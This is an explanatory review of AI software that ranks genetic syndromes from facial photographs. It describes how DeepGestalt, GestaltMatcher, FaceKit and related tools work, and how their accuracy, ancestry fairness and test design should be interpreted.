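# Facial analysis AI for diagnosing genetic syndromes: accuracy, fairness, consent and misuse

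## Genetic syndromes, faces and the software that compares them

Many genetic disorders change the shape of the face. Over the past two decades, researchers and companies have built software that looks for these changes in an ordinary photograph. The software compares a patient's face with the faces of people who already have a diagnosis and returns a list of disorders, ranked by similarity. Clinical geneticists, the doctors who specialise in genetic disease, use the list to get ideas about which disorders to test for. The two best-known systems are DeepGestalt, which the company FDNA offers in its app Face2Gene, and GestaltMatcher, which a group at University Hospital Bonn develops alongside a collection of patient photographs, the GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB).

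A genetic syndrome is a set of signs that occur together and share a genetic cause. Each syndrome is rare. In Europe a disease usually counts as rare if fewer than one person in 2,000 has it, and there are at least 7,000 rare genetic diseases, according to *GestaltMML*, a paper on software that combines photographs with clinical text. Together, though, rare diseases affect an estimated 3.5 to 5.9% of the world's population, according to a figure cited in *Multi-Level Evidence Aggregation for Robust Facial Phenotype Retrieval* (Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues, 2026).

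### Why a genetic change can show in the face

People with Williams syndrome are missing a short stretch of one of their two copies of chromosome 7, containing roughly 25 to 28 genes. One of these genes carries the instructions for elastin, the protein that lets artery walls stretch, and many people with the syndrome have a narrowed aorta. They also tend to have a broad forehead, a short nose with a full tip, full cheeks and a wide mouth. A single deletion can have all these effects because most genes are active in more than one tissue. The face is especially vulnerable because it forms early in pregnancy from several separate swellings that have to grow, meet and fuse on schedule. A gene at half its usual dose can change the face's proportions, and so can extra gene copies, as in Down syndrome, which is caused by a third copy of chromosome 21.

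Different mutations in the same gene can produce different facial features. *Artificial intelligence-driven genotype–epigenotype–phenotype approaches to resolve challenges in syndrome diagnostics* (2025) used GestaltMatcher to compare 38 photographs of people whose MN1 gene produces a shortened protein. Ten photographs were of people whose protein was cut short towards its start, and 28 were of people whose protein was cut short towards its end. The software placed the two groups in separate clusters, consistent with the facial differences clinicians had already described. The sample was small, and the result does not show how either change affects the face as it develops.

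The share of genetic disorders that produce a recognisable face is less certain than the literature suggests. Ferry, Steinberg and colleagues (2014), in *Diagnostically relevant facial gestalt information from ordinary photos*, wrote that 30 to 40% of genetic disorders involve abnormalities of the face or skull, a figure they took from an earlier paper. Hustinx and colleagues cite them for the stronger claim that 30 to 40% have *recognisable* facial phenotypes, but a disorder can affect the skull without making its patients look alike. Goel, Dudding-Byth and Kamien (2026) note in their review *AI-Guided Systems Neurogenomics in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* that some neurodevelopmental disorders have no consistent facial pattern.

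### How clinicians read a face

A dysmorphic feature is an unusual body feature that may point to a syndrome. Geneticists work with these features in two ways.

One way to recognise a genetic syndrome is by its gestalt, the overall look of a face. An experienced clinician can often recognise Down syndrome on sight, as one recognises a relative, without examining each feature separately. This skill depends on what the clinician has seen before. A clinician who has never met a patient with a particular ultra-rare syndrome has no gestalt to recall, and clinicians can miss an unusual case of a common syndrome for a similar reason.

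The other way is to describe the face as a list of clinical features. The standard vocabulary for this is the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), which gives each feature a fixed term, such as "hypertelorism" for widely spaced eyes. In *AI-Based Facial Phenotyping Supports a Shared Molecular Axis* (2025), a clinical geneticist recorded each patient's face with a questionnaire of 42 HPO terms. Several terms together narrow the possibilities far more than one term usually can, since a feature like hypertelorism occurs in a great many disorders. Because the terms are standard, a computer can compare the list with the known profiles of diseases and genes. Goel and colleagues stress that precise terms improve the ranking of candidate genes, while a vague or incomplete list weakens it.

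Software can also do some of the work of recording facial features. *FaceKit* (2026) derives 120 measurements from a frontal photograph and expresses each as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of a reference population. This is closer to listing individual features as HPO terms, whereas DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher are designed to capture the overall appearance of the face.

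### The search for a diagnosis

Families often wait years for a diagnosis. Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues (2018) wrote in *DeepGestalt*, the preprint that introduced FDNA's system, that most patients see a genetic expert only years after the first symptoms, and that the work-up can then last years or even decades. Clinicians call this the diagnostic odyssey. It is long partly because there are so many candidate syndromes, and partly because clinicians must choose among tests that range from looking at whole chromosomes, through searching for missing or extra pieces, to reading the patient's entire genome. Luck also plays a part, and the GestaltMatcher Database's leaflet for patients emphasizes the importance of meeting a specialist who happens to have the right idea.

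Sequencing has eased the problem but not removed it. Each person's genome differs from the reference sequence in about 4 million places, and Ferry and colleagues estimate that each person has around 400 very rare variants that are likely to cause disease. They report that in 2014, clinical sequencing projects found no diagnosis for about 80% of patients. Yields have risen since then, but Goel and colleagues note in 2026 that a considerable share of people with neurodevelopmental disorders still have no molecular diagnosis. Facial features can help narrow the search. If the laboratory finds suspicious changes in three genes, and the patient looks like the known patients for one of them, the clinician has a reason to start with that gene.

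A diagnosis can guide a child's medical care and help the parents. If a child has Williams syndrome, doctors know to examine the aorta and check the calcium level in the blood. The parents learn that the deletion usually arises by chance, so another child of theirs is unlikely to have it. They can also decline further diagnostic tests and find other families. Gurovich and colleagues mention that early diagnosis helps doctors catch problems such as heart disease, breathing problems and developmental delay, and gives access to screening programmes that require a diagnosis. It seldom brings a cure. The benefits described here don't depend on how the diagnosis is made, and whether the software brings one sooner requires separate evidence.

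### Recognising a person and recognising a syndrome

Facial recognition matches a face to a known person. Facial phenotyping describes or classifies a person's facial features for medical purposes and produces the name of a condition. A recognition system has to match two photographs of the same girl and distinguish her from her sister, whereas a phenotyping system has to group two unrelated children with Williams syndrome, even if one is a toddler in Lagos and the other a teenager in Oslo.

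The networks used to identify syndromes are nonetheless closely related to those used for face recognition, because patient photographs are scarce. Face recognition systems of the late 2010s learned from between half a million and 260 million images, more than any rare syndrome can supply. Gurovich and colleagues therefore trained their network first on ordinary face recognition, with 494,414 public photographs of 10,575 people, and then retrained it on patients to distinguish syndromes instead of identities. The Bonn group also starts from face recognition networks. Its current system averages the results of three, of which Hustinx and colleagues retrained two on patients and left the third unchanged. Two of FDNA's founders, Moti Shniberg and Lior Wolf, also came from Face.com, a facial recognition company that Facebook later bought.

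So there is a real distinction in purpose and in what developers train a network to separate, but a network that has learned to separate syndromes might still be able to tell individuals apart.

### Training sets, test sets and top-k accuracy

A network learns from a training set, a collection of photographs each labelled with the right answer. Developers measure its performance on a test set, which contains photographs not used in training. GestaltMatcher needs a third collection, the gallery, which stores the records of diagnosed patients that it compares with each new face.

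Because the networks derive from facial recognition, the software may match a boy to himself if one photograph of him is in the gallery and another is in the test set, and this would count as a correct diagnosis. Hustinx and colleagues kept every test patient out of the gallery to prevent this. Gurovich and colleagues describe removing training images and duplicates from their test set, which is a weaker safeguard if a patient had two different photographs.

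The usual score is top-k accuracy, the share of test photographs for which the right syndrome is among the first *k* suggestions. If the right syndrome comes first for 40 of 100 test photographs and is in the first ten for 70, top-1 accuracy is 40% and top-10 accuracy is 70%. Top-10 accuracy is the relevant figure for a clinician who plans to read all ten suggestions.

Two published scores with the same label can measure different things. A test set might contain 90 photographs of Down syndrome and one photograph each of ten rarer syndromes. A program that gets every case of Down syndrome right and everything else wrong would score 90% if every photograph counted equally, but 9% if its accuracy were averaged over the eleven syndromes. Hustinx and colleagues average within each patient, then within each disorder, then across disorders, which keeps a few well-represented conditions from dominating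 the score. Gurovich and colleagues tested only patients with one of the 216 syndromes that DeepGestalt then covered, so the right answer was always available to the program. A top-k score from such a test does not measure how the program handles a healthy child, or a child whose syndrome is missing from its list.

### Ancestry groups

Disease, age, sex and ancestry all shape a face. Hallowell, Parker and Nellåker (2018) explain in *Big data phenotyping in rare diseases* that software therefore has to learn which features belong to a disorder and which to a patient's background, and that it can do so only from a sufficiently varied training set. For example, a fold of skin at the inner corner of the eye is a useful sign of Down syndrome in a child of Norwegian descent but an ordinary trait in much of East Asia.

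To check for problems like this, researchers group patients by ancestry, using whatever broad categories the dataset records, such as European, African or Asian. These labels are crude and don't mark biological boundaries. "Asian" can put a family from Tamil Nadu together with one from Hokkaido, and "African" covers the most genetically varied populations in the world. People of mixed descent fit none of the categories, and some records list no ancestry at all. A difference in accuracy between two groups is good evidence that the software works less well for some patients than for others, though it is little help in identifying which patients within a group are affected.

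### From eight syndromes to 710

In a comparison by Gurovich and colleagues, no early program covered more than 15 syndromes, several were trained on fewer than a hundred patient images, and many addressed only a yes-or-no question, such as whether a child had one particular syndrome. Photographers usually had to control the pose and lighting as well.

Ferry and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, dropped that last requirement in 2014. They collected 1,363 pictures of people with eight syndromes, among them Down, Williams and fragile X, and 1,515 pictures of healthy people, all from public sources on the internet. A clinician on the team checked the diagnoses. In the raw data the largest differences between pictures came from lighting, pose and expression, so the team reweighted the measurements until faces with the same syndrome lay close together. They named the result the Clinical Face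 Phenotype Space. Most importantly, when they tested it on syndromes left out of the training, patients with the same syndrome also tended to lie near one another, on average about 28 times more tightly than expected by chance.

FDNA, which says it started in 2011, trained DeepGestalt on more than 26,000 cases that doctors had uploaded to Face2Gene. The preprint came out in 2018 and the journal version in 2019. Five of the preprint's eleven authors worked for FDNA and four others advised it. DeepGestalt sorts faces into a fixed set of syndromes and needs several patients with each syndrome to learn it, which excludes the rarest disorders.

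GestaltMatcher, which Bonn researchers and FDNA staff published in 2022, returned to the 2014 idea of a space in which similar faces lie close together. It can match a new patient to a disorder even if the gallery includes only one patient diagnosed with it. Hustinx and colleagues report that by August 2026 the GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB) held 15,381 images of 11,548 patients with 710 disorders, 361 of which were represented by six patients or fewer.

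The two lines now have separate owners. According to *Studieninformation deutsch*, the information sheet for German patients, a German non-profit called the Association for Genome Diagnostics (AGD) operates the GestaltMatcher Database (GMDB), while an institute at the University of Bonn leads the study and analyses the data. AGD describes GestaltMatcher as open source. Clinicians can run it in a phone app or inside GMDB, where they can add HPO terms. Researchers elsewhere can apply for the photographs, and Hustinx and colleagues know of no other large, structured collection of this kind that outsiders can use.

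FDNA keeps its own database and runs Face2Gene, which shows the doctor 30 suggestions from DeepGestalt. Another program in Face2Gene shares the name GestaltMatcher but searches FDNA's gallery, so a "GestaltMatcher" result can come from either of two collections. FDNA's gallery held 4,300 images when *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* (2025) used it. FDNA has since added a free app for parents.

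Figures on how many people use Face2Gene come from its seller, FDNA. The company states that 70% of the world's geneticists use its technology, in more than 10,000 medical centres and over 130 countries. FDNA's *2018 year in review* already put the share at more than 70% of clinical geneticists, at over 2,000 institutions. It is hard to interpret a share that has stayed the same for eight years while the number of sites has grown fivefold, so it is probably safest to conclude only that Face2Gene is a familiar tool among specialists.

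## How a photograph becomes a ranked list of syndromes

Software first finds the child's face in a family photograph, straightens it and crops out everything else. A neural network then converts the cropped image into numbers, and a last step uses those numbers to rank syndromes. DeepGestalt and GestaltMatcher prepare the photograph in much the same way and differ mainly in the last step. DeepGestalt scores the face against a fixed list of syndromes, while GestaltMatcher finds the most similar patients in a gallery. FaceKit, a newer toolkit, measures the face but relies on other programs for the ranking.

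### Finding and straightening the face

Gurovich and colleagues describe how DeepGestalt prepares a photograph. A series of networks first looks for a front-facing face, a search the team adjusted to work well on children with genetic syndromes. Another program then places 130 landmarks on the face, such as the corners of the eyes, starting with a few and adding the rest in stages. The software uses these landmarks to calculate the head's tilt and apparent size, then brings the face into a roughly standard position and crops it.

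The August 2026 version of GestaltMatcher, which Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues describe, aligns a face using only five landmarks. A detector called RetinaFace finds the face, and the software lines up the eyes, nose and mouth with a standard template to produce a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. DeepGestalt uses greyscale crops of 100 by 100 pixels. A phone photograph has several million pixels and these crops have about ten thousand, so most fine detail, such as skin texture, is lost before the network receives the picture.

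Alignment standardizes the position, size and tilt of the face, but two photographs of the same child can still differ in lighting, expression and age. The model has to be trained to handle these differences.

### DeepGestalt: a score for each syndrome on a list

DeepGestalt cuts the aligned face into overlapping regions and has a separate network for each. The regions include the full face, its upper and lower halves, a band from ear to ear, the eyes and the nose. Each network has ten convolutional layers, whose small filters pass over the image and respond to patterns, from simple ones such as edges in the first layers to larger arrangements of features in the later ones. The final layer has one output for each syndrome, 216 in the version described in the preprint.

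During the initial training on face recognition, the network's last layer had one output for each person in the dataset. The developers replaced this layer with one that had 216 outputs and continued training on patients. They ran through the patient photographs 500 times, ten times as often as the face recognition photographs. A network can memorise its training set when it sees so few pictures so many times. To make this harder, the developers rotated, shifted, zoomed and mirrored each crop at random, mostly by small amounts. Without these variations, the networks quickly began to memorise, especially the ones that received only part of the face.

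For each region, the network computes a raw score *s* for every syndrome. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

share of syndrome *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*₂₁₆)]

In a version with only three syndromes, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 would become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. DeepGestalt averages each syndrome's shares over all the regions and sorts the syndromes by their averages.

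The average depends on the size of each region's shares, so it only loosely resembles the majority vote to which Gurovich and colleagues compare it. If five regions slightly favour Noonan syndrome and the sixth strongly favours Williams syndrome, Williams can still come first. In the Gurovich test, the full-face network alone had the right syndrome among its first five suggestions for 77.5% of the photographs and the eye network for 60.4%, while the average of all the regions reached 83.7%. These results support using several regions, and the networks evidently make partly different mistakes.

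The fixed last layer is also why DeepGestalt cannot name a syndrome it was not trained on. *GestaltMatch* (Hsieh, Bar-Haim and colleagues, 2020), an early conference abstract on the Bonn system, explains that for each patient, training raises the activity of the one output that corresponds to the patient's syndrome. A syndrome absent from training has no output. A child with that syndrome still receives a complete ranking, because the shares always add up to 1 across the listed syndromes.

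A syndrome can get a large share even when the face fits it badly, because softmax keeps the differences between the raw scores and discards their overall level. Subtracting 7 from each raw score in the example gives −5, −6 and −7, which would mean a worse fit to all three syndromes, but the shares are still 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Face2Gene has a separate program, D-Score, for distinguishing children who have dysmorphic features and a rare genetic disease from unaffected children. *An Artificial Intelligence Approach to the Craniofacial Recapitulation of Crisponi/Cold-Induced Sweating Syndrome* explains that the program's developers trained it on photographs of both groups. In the version used in that paper, a score above 0.75 counted as a sign that the child belonged to the first group. D-Score doesn't suggest which syndrome the child might have, and it works only for children.

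To add a syndrome to DeepGestalt, the developers have to collect photographs of several patients who have it, enlarge the network's last layer and retrain the network. They can also shorten the list of possible answers. Gurovich and colleagues built a version with five outputs, one for each of five genes that can cause Noonan syndrome. It picked the right gene for 16 of 25 test photographs, compared with about five expected from guessing. This version is useful only if a doctor already knows that the patient has Noonan syndrome, because it can only choose among those five genes.

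### GestaltMatcher: a search for similar patients

The first version of GestaltMatcher used the same type of network as DeepGestalt, but without the last layer, which combines a list of 320 numbers into scores for the syndromes. GestaltMatcher instead keeps this list, called an embedding, as a description of the face. The software stores an embedding for every photograph in the gallery. When a doctor submits a new photograph, the software computes its embedding and measures its distance from each stored one.

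The measure is cosine distance. One can picture an embedding as an arrow, though in hundreds of dimensions instead of two or three. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two arrows, *u* and *v*:

distance(*u*, *v*) = 1 − (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

To get *u* · *v*, one multiplies each number in *u* by the matching number in *v* and adds up the products. ‖*u*‖ is the length of the arrow *u*. The distance is 0 when two arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

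Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers and that a new patient's embedding is (1, 0). The gallery holds one patient with syndrome A, at (0.8, 0.6), and one with syndrome B, at (0.6, 0.8). All of these embeddings have length 1, so the distance to A is 1 − (1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6) = 0.2. The distance to B is 0.4, so A ranks first. A clinic then adds a patient with syndrome C, which was not in the training data, to the gallery at (0.96, 0.28). The distance to C is 0.04, so C moves to the top of the list without the network being retrained.

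Several of the closest photographs often show patients with the same disorder. If the five nearest show disorders A, B, B, C and B, the standard method keeps the first appearance of each and returns the list A, B, C. The list can also be longer than DeepGestalt's 30 suggestions, and the web interface tested in *Validation of 3 Computer-Aided Facial Phenotyping Tools (DeepGestalt, GestaltMatcher, and D-Score)* could show up to 100.

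The network that produces the embedding learned to separate syndromes other than C, so the search can find C only if the embedding also captures what is distinctive about C's patients. Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues measured how much this matters in the current system. They trained their networks only on the 349 disorders with more than six patients each, and the other disorders appeared only in the gallery. The average distance between two photographs was 0.966 for patients with different disorders, 0.746 for patients with the same disorder if the networks had trained on that disorder, and 0.799 if they had not.

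Despite the difference in averages, the distances for same-disorder and different-disorder pairs overlap considerably. In a random draw of one pair of each kind, the same-disorder pair is closer about 96% of the time for the trained disorders and 83% of the time for the others. Errors are still likely in a search because it compares the new face with patients who have hundreds of wrong disorders, and a chance resemblance to just one of them can put the wrong disorder first. The original matcher was more flexible than a classifier built on the same network, but less accurate on well-known syndromes.

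Because the distance compares any two faces, researchers can also use it to check whether groups of patients look alike. *Biallelic variants in the noncoding RNA gene RNU4-2 cause a recessive neurodevelopmental syndrome* (2026) applied it to 11 people with changes in both copies of the gene RNU4-2 and 90 people with ReNU syndrome, which usually results from a change in one copy. The researchers left the ReNU patients out of the training, since training the network to group them would have biased the comparison. As a baseline, they measured the distances among 100 people with 100 different disorders.

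### The 2023 upgrade

GestaltMatcher's first network resembled AlexNet, an image recognition design from 2012. Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues replaced it with much deeper networks called iResNets in *Improving Deep Facial Phenotyping for Ultra-Rare Disorder Verification Using Model Ensembles* (2023). The current system uses one iResNet with 50 layers and two with 100. Deep networks are hard to train because the corrections that training sends back from the output can fade before they reach the early layers. An iResNet has shortcuts that add the input of a group of layers to their output, which gives the corrections a more direct path back.

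The new networks also start from a different kind of face recognition training. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. The loss used here, ArcFace, assigns each person in the training set a reference direction. It is computed from the angle between that direction and the embedding of the person's photograph, plus a fixed margin.

Suppose a photograph lies 40 degrees from the right person's direction and 60 degrees from the nearest other person's. The network already identifies the person correctly, but ArcFace adds its usual margin of about 29 degrees to the 40, making 69. Because 69 is more than 60, training continues to pull the photograph towards the right person's direction. Photographs of the same person end up close together, with wider gaps between people. Since ArcFace works with angles, its embeddings are also well suited to a search by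 cosine distance.

Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues used ArcFace only for the earlier training on ordinary faces. For the later training on patients, they used a standard classification loss and gave each disorder a weight between 0.5 and 1. Such weights are commonly used to keep disorders with many photographs from dominating the training.

Each of the system's three networks receives four versions of the photograph: the original, a greyscale copy, a mirror image and a greyscale mirror image. Together they produce twelve embeddings of 512 numbers each. For each photograph in the gallery, the software computes a cosine distance for each of the twelve embeddings and averages the results. Comparing one new photograph with a gallery of about 13,700 requires about 164,000 distance calculations.

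One of the three networks was trained for general face recognition, not on patients. Hustinx, Hellmann and colleagues combined such networks with disorder-specific ones to improve the results for ultra-rare disorders that were absent from training. This plausibly helps because training on known disorders makes a network less sensitive to facial differences that don't distinguish those disorders from one another. Some of those differences may matter for an unfamiliar disorder, and a general face recognition network still responds to them.

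### Pooling several photographs and several patients

The 2023 system still ranked each disorder by its single closest photograph, which favours disorders with many photographs in the gallery. A disorder with 300 photographs has far more chances than one with two to include a picture that happens to resemble the new patient. One unusual or badly lit picture can also put the wrong disorder at the top of the list.

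In August 2026, Hustinx, Kaffiné and colleagues published a way to reduce these problems without retraining the networks. If a patient has several photographs, the software averages their embeddings before the search. On the gallery side, it computes an average embedding for each disorder, called a centroid. It averages the photographs of each patient first and then averages over the patients, so a child with ten photographs counts no more than a child with one. Finally, it combines the distance to the centroid with the distance to the nearest photograph:

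combined distance = 0.75 × distance to centroid + 0.25 × distance to nearest photograph

This can change a ranking. In the earlier example, suppose the new patient is still at (1, 0) but syndromes A and C now have two patients each.

| Syndrome | Patients in the gallery | Distance to nearest | Distance to centroid | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
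| C | (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1) | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| B | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Under the old rule, syndrome C would rank first because one of its patients lies very close to the new patient. But C's other patient lies far away, so C's centroid is farther from the new patient. The two patients with syndrome A differ from the new patient in opposite directions, so their differences cancel out in the average and A ranks first.

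A centroid can also mislead, because some disorders look different at different ages or have more than one typical face. In the earlier study of the MN1 gene, for example, patients fell into two separate clusters. An average over both groups might fall between them and resemble neither, which is the reason for keeping some weight on the nearest photograph.

The researchers chose the weight of 0.75 from five candidates by testing on 1,080 patients whom they had kept out of the training, all with disorders that the networks had trained on. A later check suggested that the centroid alone works slightly better for disorders with few photographs, where the nearest one adds little information. The fixed weight was at most about one percentage point worse than the best weight for each group.

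Together, the changes raised top-1 accuracy from 38.5% to 48.8% for disorders the networks were trained on and from 19.4% to 23.8% for the others. The most practical finding for a clinic is probably that adding a second photograph raised top-1 accuracy by 6 to 7 percentage points for patients with a disorder in the first group. A third and fourth photograph added less, and extra photographs helped less with the other disorders. All of these tests used one database and one set of networks, so the size of the gains elsewhere is unknown.

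### FaceKit: measurements that a doctor can check

None of the 512 numbers in an embedding measures a specific feature, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. A doctor can look at the matching patients and judge whether they resemble the new one, but can't tell from the numbers why they matched. FaceKit, from October 2026, instead uses 120 measurements that each have a definition.

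The software first places 478 landmarks on the face with MediaPipe, a free face-tracking tool from Google, and estimates which way the head is facing. By default, it marks a photograph as unsuitable if the head is turned sideways or tipped up or down by more than 15 degrees, or tilted towards a shoulder by more than 10. This screening is stricter than a clinically supervised check. In a separate collection of children's portraits that had all passed such a check as frontal, *FaceKit* rejected 106 of the 454 faces on which it could place landmarks.

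Smaller head turns still distort the measurements, so FaceKit corrects for them. If a head turns sideways by an angle θ, a landmark appears in the photograph at the horizontal position

*x* = *X* cos θ + *Z* sin θ

where *X* is its position across the face and *Z* is its depth. The turn therefore shifts the tip of the nose by a different amount from the corner of an eye, which lies further back. To reverse the shift, the software needs a depth for every landmark, and it takes this from a fixed table that describes an average face. MediaPipe also estimates depth from each photograph, but with those estimates, repeat photographs of the same patient agreed less well. On a computer-generated face turned by 20 degrees, the correction changed the measured asymmetry of the face by 53% and the spacing of the eyes by less than 0.1%.

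FaceKit then calculates distances, angles, curves and proportions. It divides the distances by a reference length on the same face, such as the width across the cheekbones, so that how far the camera was from the face doesn't affect them. Low resolution is harder to correct. The measurements are fairly stable down to about 128 pixels on the shorter side of the image, but at 64 pixels, 86 of the 120 measurements shift by more than a tenth of a standard deviation.

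A ratio means little until one knows what is usual. FaceKit therefore converts each measurement into a z-score:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / SD

The mean and standard deviation (SD) come from a reference population. The software supplies one made up of 886 photographs of people under 20 from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs. All of them passed the same head-pose check as the patients' photographs, but that check does not test how well the reference suits people of different ancestries.

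Hypertelorism, or widely spaced eyes, is a typical feature of Crouzon syndrome, in which some of the joints between the skull bones close too early. FaceKit measures it as the distance between the centres of the irises divided by the width across the cheekbones. Among 50 disorders from GMDB, patients with Crouzon syndrome had the highest average ratio, 0.532, compared with 0.465 for the other disorders. Across all 238 patients whose records listed hypertelorism, whatever their disorder, the ratio averaged 1.04 standard deviations above the reference, a larger deviation than for any of the other 119 measurements.

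So the measurement picks up the right feature, but it is weak evidence about one child. If the ratio follows a normal distribution, about 15% of the reference population would have a z-score above 1.04.

Some of the other measurements did less well. The researchers linked facial HPO terms to measurements and found that patients with a term deviated from the reference in the expected direction for 62 of 84 terms. Of the 78 terms with enough patients for a statistical test, 33 showed a clear difference in the expected direction, 6 showed a clear difference in the opposite direction, and 39 showed no clear difference.

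One can trace these failures to FaceKit's formulas, which wouldn't be possible with an embedding. FaceKit measures full cheeks as the area of the cheeks divided by the square of the face's width. The patients whose records listed full cheeks also had broader faces, which may have lowered the ratio even though their cheeks were fuller. For eyebrows that meet in the middle, FaceKit measures the gap between the inner ends of the brows. The clinician sees hair in that gap, which a distance between two landmarks doesn't capture.

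### From measurements and features to a diagnosis

FaceKit describes a face but doesn't rank syndromes. Its z-scores can help a clinician choose HPO terms, and other programs can rank disorders from those terms. One of them, LIRICAL, uses likelihood ratios, which express how much more common a feature is among people with a disorder than among people without it. If 80% of patients with a disorder have widely spaced eyes, compared with 4% of other patients, finding this feature multiplies the odds of the disorder by 20. The program can multiply the ratios for several features together if the features are independent, but facial features often aren't, because a broad face changes several proportions at once.

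Hellmann, Hustinx and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Classification via Cascading Feature Elimination*, trained networks to choose the HPO terms directly. Their system, FaceMesh2HPO, also starts from 478 landmarks, here in three dimensions, and has a separate network for each of 107 terms. The networks follow the hierarchy of the HPO, in which a broad term such as an abnormality of the eye branches into more specific ones. After training the network for a broad term, the software finds the points on the face that contributed little and removes them before training the networks for the terms below it, so a network for a specific feature of the eye can work without most of the points on the chin.

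Finding reliable labels was the hard part. Records in GMDB list the features a patient has, but if a feature is missing from a record, the patient may lack it or the doctor may not have written it down. Hellmann and colleagues therefore recruited 124 people with medical backgrounds to mark features as present, absent or uncertain, initially without showing them the diagnosis. After checks, 1,230 photographs of people with ten disorders remained. Results varied widely between features. The best networks separated patients with a feature from patients without it quite well, while the weakest did little better than chance, mostly on narrowly defined features with few examples.

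Unlike a predicted syndrome, predicted terms such as "widely spaced eyes" and "thin upper lip" remain useful if the child has a disorder that nobody has described yet, because they are still true of the child.

### Adding genome data and clinical text

Sequencing a patient's exome, the part of the genome that contains the instructions for proteins, usually produces a long list of rare variants, most of them harmless. According to *GestaltMML*, PEDIA ("prioritisation of exome data by image analysis") reinterprets such a list by combining DeepGestalt's scores for the patient's face with evidence about the individual variants.

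Suppose a patient has suspicious variants in two genes. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how damaging each variant looks, the variant in the first gene scores 0.9 and the variant in the second scores 0.7. But the patient's face scores only 0.05 for the syndrome that the first gene causes and 0.6 for the syndrome that the second gene causes. Adding the scores puts the second gene ahead, 1.3 to 0.95. PEDIA's actual calculation is more elaborate, but it also uses the fact that the genetic evidence and the face can each rule out candidates that the other leaves open. Many syndromes resemble one another, but a patient will usually have a suspicious variant in only a few of the genes that cause them.

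PEDIA's facial analysis is limited to the syndromes on DeepGestalt's fixed list. If the causative gene belongs to a syndrome outside that list, the variant has to be identified without support from the photograph. PEDIA also requires sequencing, so it can help to interpret a genetic test but not to decide whether to order one.

*PhenoScore quantifies phenotypic variation for rare genetic diseases* (Dingemans, Hinne and colleagues, 2023) introduced PhenoScore, which needs no genome data. It combines a photograph with HPO terms, which can cover seizures, heart defects and other features that a photograph doesn't show. The software measures how similar a patient's terms are to those of other patients. It passes this similarity and numbers that describe the face to a support vector machine, a standard program that learns from examples where to draw the boundary between two groups.

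GestaltMML combines photographs with clinical text in a single network. The GestaltMML paper criticises PEDIA and PhenoScore for scoring each kind of evidence separately and then merging the scores by a hand-chosen rule. It argues that such systems cannot learn how the kinds of evidence interact, and that they cope badly when one kind is missing. The general point is sound, although the description fits PhenoScore imperfectly. PhenoScore uses a support vector machine, which learns its boundary from data. A low nasal bridge is ordinary in a baby and more noteworthy in a ten-year-old. A program that scores the face before considering the child's age cannot treat the two differently. A network that receives the photograph and the clinical information together can learn the difference, provided its training set contains enough children of both ages.

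Hellmann and colleagues note that the HPO terms used by PhenoScore may be enough to identify the syndrome without the photograph. A clinician also has to examine the patient and choose these terms before the software can produce a result. If the terms include facial features, a feature such as a wide mouth is counted twice, once from the photograph and once from the clinician's list. A good result from a system that uses both is therefore little evidence of the photograph's value unless the researchers also run the system without it.

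## How accurate the tools are and what a result means

In FDNA's best-known test, DeepGestalt put the right syndrome among its first ten suggestions for 91% of the photographs. *Workflow analysis and evaluation of a next-generation phenotyping tool* (Wenderott, Krups and colleagues, 2025) still gives this figure, rounded to 90%, when describing Face2Gene. But a doctor can't use it to work out how many of the children who come to a clinic will have their syndrome among the ten, or how likely any suggested syndrome is to be right, because both depend on which children are photographed.

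### DeepGestalt's 91%

Gurovich and colleagues took their test photographs from Face2Gene. They started with every case from a certain period in which the patient had been diagnosed with one of the 216 syndromes on DeepGestalt's list. After discarding unsuitable pictures, such as those without a frontal face, they had 502 photographs covering 92 syndromes. DeepGestalt ranked the right syndrome first for 60.0% of them and in the top ten for 91.0%.

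FDNA chose the cases by a rule, which left less room for picking flattering examples. The rule still made the test easier than clinical work, because it excluded patients without a diagnosis, for whom doctors most need suggestions. According to the supplement to the journal version, *Identifying facial phenotypes of genetic disorders using deep learning* (Gurovich, Hanani and colleagues, 2019), the 502 photographs show 375 people, of whom only 248 had a molecularly confirmed diagnosis. Doctors presumably diagnosed many of the other 127 partly by their faces. People diagnosed this way tend to have faces typical of their syndrome, and some of their doctors may already have seen DeepGestalt's suggestions in the app.

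The researchers estimated how well guessing would do by shuffling the diagnoses among the photographs a million times. On average, DeepGestalt's first ten suggestions still included the "right" syndrome for 17.8% of the photographs. Drawing ten of the 216 syndromes at random would succeed less than 5% of the time. The shuffled figure is higher probably because a few syndromes had up to 39 photographs each and DeepGestalt suggested them often. Compared with 17.8%, 91% is still a strong result.

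Two patients with the same syndrome can get very different lists. In a second test, on 329 published photographs, DeepGestalt ranked 3MC syndrome second for two photographs of patients who had it and 110th for another. There is also some doubt about which network achieved the 91% accuracy. The preprint gives 26,190 training images, while Inside Precision Medicine's *AI helps turn facial photos to rare disease diagnosis* gives 17,000 for the journal version, but both report the same accuracy on 502 images.

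### Software against specialists

The preprint also states that DeepGestalt outperformed clinical experts in three experiments. One reused 32 photographs from an earlier study, 23 of them showing people with Cornelia de Lange syndrome. The 65 specialists in that study were right 75% of the time, barely better than the 72% they would have scored by saying that every photograph showed the syndrome. DeepGestalt got 31 right (97%). Another used 25 photographs, ten of them showing people with Angelman syndrome. Twenty specialists averaged 71%, while DeepGestalt got 23 right (92%) and missed two people with the syndrome.

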